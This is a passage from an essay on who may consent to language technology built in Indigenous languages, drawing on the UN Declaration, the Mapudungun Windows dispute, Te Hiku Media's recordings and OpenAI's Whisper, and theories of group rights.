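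In the pool case, most of these views support having the chatbot refuse, say whom to ask, and make an exception if the water is poisonous. A vote of all the chatbot's users might not support this, and relativism would leave the matter to whichever culture controlled the machine. But even the views that agree assume that someone has told the developer the family's rule. If the teenager's aunt says the ceremony is no longer necessary and her uncle says it is, the developer can't use any of these theories to decide whom to believe.

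## Who may decide for a language community?

A family of forty can discuss a disagreement about a ceremony together, but a language community may have thousands of members in several countries, most of whom will never meet. Many Indigenous organisations nevertheless claim that such a community has the right to set terms for technology in its language, or to refuse it.

A community's claim to control is more convincing for some things than for others. A community might want control over particular recordings and stories, over shared matters such as spelling, or over the language itself, so that nobody could build a tool in it without permission. The law protects recordings fairly well, though it often gives the rights to the wrong people. The law offers almost no support for control over every use of a language.

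### The UN Declaration and the CARE principles

Supporters of the claim rely above all on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The General Assembly adopted it in September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, and the four countries that voted against it (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have since endorsed it. Five articles matter most for language technology:

- Article 3 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination.
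- Article 13 covers the right to revitalise, use, develop and pass on their languages, oral traditions and writing systems.
- Article 18 covers the right to take part in decisions that affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures.
- Article 19 requires states to consult those representatives, in order to obtain free, prior and informed consent, before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect the people concerned.
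- Article 31 covers the right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property in these.

Article 13 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples covers the right to use and develop languages, but not to control what other people do with them. Article 31 covers control over cultural heritage, but does not list languages among its examples. A family's story clearly falls under Article 31, while ordinary verbs would fall under it only if someone could argue that the whole language is cultural heritage.

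The Declaration is not a treaty. Universidad Diego Portales' *Derechos humanos de los pueblos indígenas* (2007), part of a yearly report on human rights in Chile, explains that declarations do not strictly bind states, but that states should respect them as a reflection of international custom, and that they may help to interpret treaties. Some countries have gone further, such as Canada, where a 2021 law commits the federal government to bringing national law into line with the Declaration. But the Declaration's duties fall mainly on states, so a community can't take a software company to court just for ignoring Article 31.

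The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 for anyone who handles Indigenous data. They complement the FAIR principles, which scientists use to try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A collection of recordings could meet all the FAIR principles without benefiting the people recorded.

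Cooper and colleagues compared CARE with similar Australian and Māori principles and found common themes, such as shared control and a fair distribution of benefits. They also found that communities share the difficulty of keeping authority over their data without missing out on technology that could help revive their languages. The principles don't settle how to do both, and a developer who ignores them risks a bad reputation but no legal penalty.

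### What copyright protects

Courts do enforce copyright, but it protects particular works, such as a recording or the text of a dictionary, and not a language's words or grammar. It also expires, and it usually belongs to a person or company rather than a community. The first owner is often whoever wrote a story down or recorded it.

The Canadian magazine Policy Options describes how a collector's copyright in recordings of Maliseet stories affected the storytellers' families. The families had bought copies of the tapes, but they could not legally copy them for the storytellers' own children or let teachers use them in Maliseet classes. Under the law at the time, these restrictions would last until 2057. The families turned down publication under the collector's copyright because they thought agreeing would mean consenting to the theft of the stories.

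The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre manages palawa kani, a language it reconstructed from the surviving fragments of up to a dozen extinct languages, and sets rules for who may use it. *Who owns a language* reports that the Centre appealed to the UN Declaration when it objected to Wikipedia's article about palawa kani. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, refused to remove the article, arguing that copyright can't stop people from using or discussing an entire language.

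That was the right result for an encyclopedia article, since a power to stop people from discussing a language would also stop them from criticizing those who manage it. But copyright gave the Maliseet families too little control over their own relatives' words. A community that wants to set terms for technology needs more control than copyright gave those families, but less than a power to stop discussion of its language.

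### Windows in Mapudungun

Mapudungun, also spelt Mapuzugun, is the language of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of southern Chile and Argentina. In November 2003 Chile's government agreed with Microsoft to produce a Mapudungun version of Windows XP. Doyle (2009), in *Políticas tecnológicas y diversidad cultural*, lists the official reasons: the software would help the language survive, strengthen bilingual schooling and give Mapuche people better access to knowledge.

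On 12 August 2005, traditional Mapuche authorities met on a historic hill, Cerro Ñielol, and wrote to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. Huilcaman, Antilao and colleagues (2005), in *Mapuche letter to Bill Gates (Microsoft)*, made several separate complaints:

- Nobody had obtained the consent of the Mapuche, whom they called the main custodians of their own heritage. The UN Declaration didn't exist yet, so they cited a UN expert's report from 1995.
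- The project would unify the spelling of Mapudungun through an alphabet that the state supported.
- Intellectual property in their heritage might pass to individuals and multinational companies. They called this piracy, and said that language and belief were the last resources they had left after losing their land.
- The main beneficiaries would be people who could afford computers, while Mapuche children still had no adequate schooling in their own language.

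They also credited Microsoft with good will and offered to talk. According to OhmyNews, Gates did not reply.

Microsoft launched the software in October 2006. According to Reuters' report *Mapuche Indians to Bill Gates*, the company said it wanted to help the Mapuche embrace the digital age and let the rest of the world see their cultural riches. It had already translated Windows into dozens of Indigenous American languages without such vocal opposition. Once Mapuche leaders went to court, Microsoft declined to comment.

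The complaint about intellectual property was the weakest, because copyright in translated menus gives Microsoft no rights over the words in them. Doyle adds that users would have to pay for a Windows licence, and reports that many Mapuche organisations supported free software instead. That was a reasonable objection to relying on one company, but people who wanted to write in Mapudungun could still use other programs.

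The complaint about spelling was much stronger. Zapata (2006), in *El romance entre tecnología y lenguas originarias*, explains that Conadi, the state's agency for Indigenous development, had chosen an alphabet called Azümchefe in 2003, against the wishes of people who preferred other alphabets. José Calfuqueo, who ran Conadi's culture and education department, thought the software would help revive the language. Desiderio Catriquir, a researcher at the Catholic University of Temuco, called Conadi's decision hasty and said Azümchefe misrepresented the sounds of Mapudungun. Putting one alphabet into the world's most widely used operating system could help settle that dispute for everyone, including people who never used the software.

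Zapata reports that, by Microsoft's account, the team included Mapuche speakers and native transcribers. Individual speakers had therefore agreed to take part, and so had a state agency, but the project lacked the agreement of an institution that the Mapuche themselves had chosen. Swerlick (2006), in *Lost in Translation*, compares the arrangement to asking the US government to help create a Sioux version of Windows.

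The Chilean state's record made it an especially poor representative. In January 2006, Chile's lower house approved a constitutional clause declaring the nation "one and indissoluble" but did not approve the next clause, which would have protected Indigenous peoples' languages and institutions. In June, Universidad Diego Portales records, Chile voted at the UN for the draft Declaration. Four months later, the state launched the software with Microsoft over the objections of Mapuche authorities.

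Press accounts of the court case conflict. Reuters reported that a judge in the southern city of Temuco had sent the case to Santiago, whereas OhmyNews reported that the Temuco appeals court agreed on 23 November to hear it. Neither outlet reported a ruling, so the case does not show what rights a court would recognise.

Aucan Huilcaman, a leader of the campaign, said he was not against the internet, but that speakers should decide whether their language was used on it. Later projects have been more collaborative. *Amulwe Kimün* (2026) presents a first speech recogniser and a quiz app for learners. The developers made the app with Mapuche speakers and Conadi and tried it out with 32 people. According to Lewis & Clark College's *Scholar Helps Build a ChatGPT for Latin America*, Chile's national AI centre has been working on translators for Mapudungun and Rapa Nui, and hopes the communities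 will take them over. These projects are an improvement if the communities can take charge of them, but working with speakers does not show that they can, since Microsoft also worked with speakers.

### Te Hiku Media and OpenAI's Whisper

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recogniser. It had decades of interviews in te reo Māori on cassette and video, and each hour took at least three hours to transcribe. Te Hiku's chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, tells the story in *Lend Me Your Voice* (2023), a podcast from Mozilla, the charity that makes the Firefox browser. Te Hiku used Mozilla's open speech software.

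Te Hiku asked dance troupes, canoe-racing teams and other groups to read sentences aloud, and collected over 300 hours of speech. Contributors wanted immediate feedback on their pronunciation, so the team also made an app that provides it. When outside developers asked to buy or license the recordings, Te Hiku refused. *Language Technologies as if People Mattered* (Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai, 2024) quotes a Te Hiku staff member who said that an earlier generation had been beaten for speaking Māori, and that now "they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

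Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. It releases data and software under its own Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, which requires anyone who wants to reuse them to ask permission. This lets Te Hiku turn down a company whose plans offer Māori nothing in return.

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a multilingual speech recogniser trained on more than 600,000 hours of audio from the web. Over 1,300 of those hours were in te reo Māori, more than four times as much as Te Hiku had collected. OpenAI did not say where the Māori recordings came from. Markl and colleagues think they probably did not include Te Hiku's protected recordings, but conclude that OpenAI built the system without meaningful consent from Māori.

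One of Mahelona's two other objections was quality. Colleagues who did not speak fluent Māori were impressed by Whisper, but a language expert judged it "absolute trash", and the team's measurements supported this. That is a good reason to have fluent speakers do the testing, but the model dated from 2022, so its failure isn't evidence against today's recognisers.

The other objection was unfair competition, since a company with enough data might one day do Te Hiku's work better than Te Hiku. This concern has grown as speech recognisers have improved, and it applies to open data too. Kathleen Siminyu, who helped collect open recordings of Kiswahili in Kenya, told Mozilla that investors ask local start-ups why they should pay for something Whisper can already do. She described plans to let those start-ups use recordings that large companies could not.

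OpenAI's best defence is that it gave Whisper away, and Te Hiku benefited. By training Whisper further on its own recordings, Te Hiku got a better speech recogniser than its previous one, which used much older technology. Te Hiku's independence therefore relied partly on other people's openness, though this doesn't show that OpenAI was entitled to the audio.

Nobody can withdraw the copies of Whisper that people have already downloaded. Te Hiku's licence protects only the recordings that Te Hiku holds, so companies can still train models on Māori recordings from other sources. Te Hiku can therefore use its licence to bargain over good data, but not to control the language.

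### The argument in 2026

The debate has since moved from who owns data to who runs the institutions that manage it. On 21 October 2026, UNESCO published conclusions from a meeting in New York it had convened with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions propose "data commons", shared arrangements through which communities set the conditions for access to their language data. Indigenous peoples would help make decisions from the earliest stages of a system's design, instead of supplying data for a system others had already planned.

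At a webinar hosted by The GovLab, Indigenous experts, including the Māori researcher Maui Hudson, discussed such commons as a middle path to control over their own data. But the proposal is not binding, and the practical programme behind it offers five or six Indigenous-led projects six months of online training and mentoring. Twenty years after the dispute in Chile, Microsoft now discusses the rules with Indigenous leaders, as the Mapuche authorities had asked. It still has far more money and lawyers than they do, so these discussions give communities little control unless they can also refuse.

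Yásnaya Aguilar Gil, an Ayuujk linguist from southern Mexico, asks for more than consent. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) explains her idea of *tequiología*, which she derives from *tequio*, unpaid collective work for the common good. Such technology would be based on reciprocity and have no patents. She thinks all languages have an equal right to be used in every area of life, and complains that states encourage storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for health care or the courts. She writes that nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages in AI if digital technology were a collective good with fair access.

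Her objection, then, is to the economic terms, not the tools. A community could freely accept a company's offer and still depend on that company for prices, repairs and permission to make changes. Marco Martínez, another Ayuujk activist, says there is no point in having the language in a system "if the code does not belong to us". This is a demanding standard. Even Te Hiku, which has gone further than most, started from software written by Mozilla and OpenAI. Aguilar Gil recognises the problem and asks how a movement like hers can avoid a purism that stops it from doing anything.

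Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, made a similar argument at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November. Hill (2026) reports her warning in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* that companies will turn Māori data into products and sell them back to Māori. She compares this to how colonial officials surveyed, mapped and then took land. At Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, she and others are considering how to bring back data already held by outsiders and store it on their own land. The comparison with land fits the loss of control and income she describes, although copying a recording leaves the original where it was.

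### External protections and internal restrictions

The arguments so far have concerned communities and companies, but members of a community will also disagree among themselves about what to accept. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished two kinds of group rights. External protections limit the wider society's power over a group, while internal restrictions limit what the group's members may do. He thinks liberals should support external protections that put groups on a more equal footing and reject internal restrictions on members' basic freedoms.

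Te Hiku's licence is mainly an external protection. It stops a company from taking the recordings, but any Māori speaker can still record herself and give the recording to anyone she likes. A rule forbidding Mapuche speakers to work on Microsoft's translation would have been an internal restriction.

During the Mapuche dispute, the linguist Jane Simpson discussed this problem in PARADISEC's *Sovereignty over languages and land* (2006). Her colleague Mark Liberman had asked whether tribal elders who licensed a language could withhold permission from someone who wanted to criticise them. Simpson replied that in the Australian societies she knows, people have an unquestioned right to speak their parents' languages, so only outsiders would need permission. A reader objected that Microsoft must have hired at least one native speaker, and asked how anyone could have rights over a person's use of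 their own language.

The reader had found the weak point in the distinction. Only a large company could translate Windows into Mapudungun, so a ban on the company would also take the option away from a Mapuche teacher who wanted it for her class. She would be in the same position as if she had been forbidden to use it, though nobody had forbidden her. An external protection is easiest to defend when members can get what they want another way, for instance from a developer who accepts the community's terms.

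Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, gave another reason for caution in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999). She argued that group rights can strengthen those who already hold power in a group, often older men, and that much of the harm happens at home, where outsiders don't see it. Philosophers now call this the problem of minorities within minorities. Suppose a young woman in the river valley wants to ask a chatbot about contraception in her own language, but the valley's council has ruled that only elders may teach such things. The council may be protecting a tradition, preventing her from learning what she needs to know, or both.

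Some of Okin's critics replied that she treated women in minority cultures as victims who could not judge their own traditions. They were right that an outsider shouldn't assume the young woman wants rescuing, but that is a reason to ask her. Okin herself wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in negotiating any group right. The UN Declaration also guarantees its rights equally to men and women, and Article 46 requires everyone who exercises them to respect human rights. A council that uses the Declaration to claim authority over language technology is bound by those limits too.

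This gives a partial answer to the teenager whose elders oppose a chatbot in her language. The elders may refuse to let a developer use their recordings, and may keep certain stories out of any system. They have a much weaker claim to stop her and her friends from training a small model on their own conversations. But she shouldn't present that model as representing everyone in the valley.

### Who belongs, and who represents them?

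Someone has to decide who belongs to a community before it can give consent. Even rough estimates of the Mapuche population differed. Reuters reported about 400,000 speakers, or two-thirds of Chile's Mapuche, while Doyle put the Mapuche population at close to a million. Limiting the vote to speakers would deny a say in the language to people whose families lost it under pressure from the state. A descent test would include people with no connection to the language and exclude fluent spouses who married in.

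Indigenous peoples may decide their membership by their own customs under Article 33 of the Declaration. In some Australian societies, according to a reply posted under PARADISEC's essay, people inherit the right to speak for a language along with rights to land and songs. Someone who learnt to speak Warumungu well would still be an outsider unless a family adopted them. Other communities are more flexible about who may do the work. Mahelona, who is Hawaiian, works on Māori technology with a Māori partner.

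Speakers abroad are a harder case. They may need a tool more than anyone, because they have no neighbours who speak the language, but they can't attend a meeting in the village. A language may also have no single homeland. The agreement between Microsoft and Chile affected a language that people also speak in Argentina, where Chile's government has no authority.

It would help to decide separately, for each decision, which members should have a say. The families of the people recorded on a tape have the best claim to decide who hears it. Spelling affects everyone who reads, writes or is learning the language, wherever they live. For a phone line at the valley's clinic, it makes sense to give most weight to the patients, including those who aren't fluent in English.

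If a community is to decide, someone has to speak for its members, but the Mapuche case supports Bird's point that no community has a single view. Seven people signed the letter to Gates, most of them as leaders or members of named communities. They had followed a traditional procedure, but seven signatures can't show what 400,000 speakers thought. Calfuqueo, who supported the software, worked for a state agency that had a stake in its success. In such cases, developers and critics can usually each find a community member who agrees with them.

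Cooper and colleagues argue for working through representative bodies partly because these can negotiate with a company on more equal terms than a single speaker can. That is a good reason, but a particular body may still not be representative. Developers can at least find out how community members chose it, whether they can replace its leaders, and whether it consulted women, young people and speakers living elsewhere. They can also publish dissenting members' objections.

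Different levels of authority can also conflict. Craig bases her work on a strategy for the *hapū*, or kinship group, Te Hiku serves communities in the far north, and te reo Māori is a national language. Te Hiku can give or refuse permission for its own recordings, but it can't consent for all Māori. A company with Te Hiku's agreement would therefore be wrong to advertise it as the agreement of all Māori.

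In Mexico, the network Rising Voices has tried discussing such questions before anyone builds a model. In May 2026 it brought together fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal or Ch'ol to discuss whether and how they wanted to engage with AI. It is right to hold this discussion first. Fifteen activists can start it, but they can't give consent for everyone else who speaks these languages, which have more than a million speakers in total.

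### The costs of refusing and of sharing

Refusal can harm people other than those who refuse. Without Windows in Mapudungun, Mapuche people who used computers would mostly have used Spanish, which doesn't help Mapudungun either. At the Internet Governance Forum's *Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age* (2025), Ole-Henrik Bjørkmo Lifjell of the Sámi Parliament's governing council listed the shortage of digital tools among the barriers Indigenous communities face. Companies may see no profit in these languages, so a community that turns down one offer may wait a long time for another.

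Sharing voice data has risks that are harder to foresee. Halcyon Lawrence, a researcher from Trinidad and Tobago who worked in the United States, used to think speech recognisers should simply be trained on more accents. On a visit home, she remembered that people there had used Patois to keep colonial authorities from understanding them. She told Mozilla she no longer knew what to recommend, because voice data also gives power to whoever holds it. Prisons and schools in the United States already use speech technology to detect aggression, and people under surveillance may be worse off if it recognises their speech more accurately.

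Refusing to release language data is usually easier to reverse than releasing it, so a badly divided community has reason to wait. But if a language has only a few elderly speakers, waiting can remove the choice, because they may die before anyone records them. They could make recordings now, keep them in a closed archive, and let the next generation decide whether to use them for AI.

### Individuals, representatives and licences

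Developers can seek permission from individual speakers, from a body that represents them, or from whoever holds the recordings. The disputes over Windows and Whisper show why one kind of permission is rarely enough.

| Form of consent | Windows in Mapudungun | Te Hiku's recogniser | Whisper | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opt-in | Speakers joined the team | Volunteers read sentences aloud | No known opt-in by Māori speakers | A few people can supply enough data to affect everyone |
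| Representative body | A state agency agreed, traditional authorities objected | A Māori broadcaster acts as guardian | No meaningful Māori consent | It may represent few people or silence some |
| Licence | No protected recordings at issue | Outsiders need permission for reuse | Te Hiku's licence did not cover audio from elsewhere | It binds only people who use the licensed material |

Everyone whose voice a developer wants to use should be able to choose whether to take part. Individual opt-in respects that freedom, but it protects shared interests badly. If 300 of the valley's 3,000 people each read aloud for an hour, a developer would have about as much speech as Te Hiku collected, even if the other 2,700 objected. Offering money makes speakers easier to recruit. Mozilla reports that one company offered speakers of Indigenous languages $45 to $90 an hour for recordings, without saying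 what the recordings were for.

A representative body can protect what individuals can't, such as a spelling system or a story that belongs to a family. It can also bargain for payment, jobs and the right to withdraw. But it should not decide whether an adult may use her own voice. A licence turns the resulting agreement into terms that a court may enforce, but somebody has to answer requests, notice breaches and pay lawyers.

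These methods work best together. Each speaker would decide about their own voice, and a representative body would decide about shared material. A licence would record both decisions and expire after a few years, so that young people and speakers abroad could reopen them. A data commons could do all this if its members controlled it and could afford to run it.

None of this would bind a company that finds its audio on the open web. PARADISEC's essay considers a legal remedy modelled on Australia's Aboriginal Land Rights Act of 1976, under which trusts hold land in common for its traditional owners and can't sell it. A trust could hold rights in a language in the same way. Simpson thought this was possible but would be hugely expensive, and that communities would usually do better to rely on politeness and on teaching outsiders what is polite. That was good advice for dealing with linguists,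 who need people to welcome them back, but it is less useful against a company that can collect a language without meeting its speakers.
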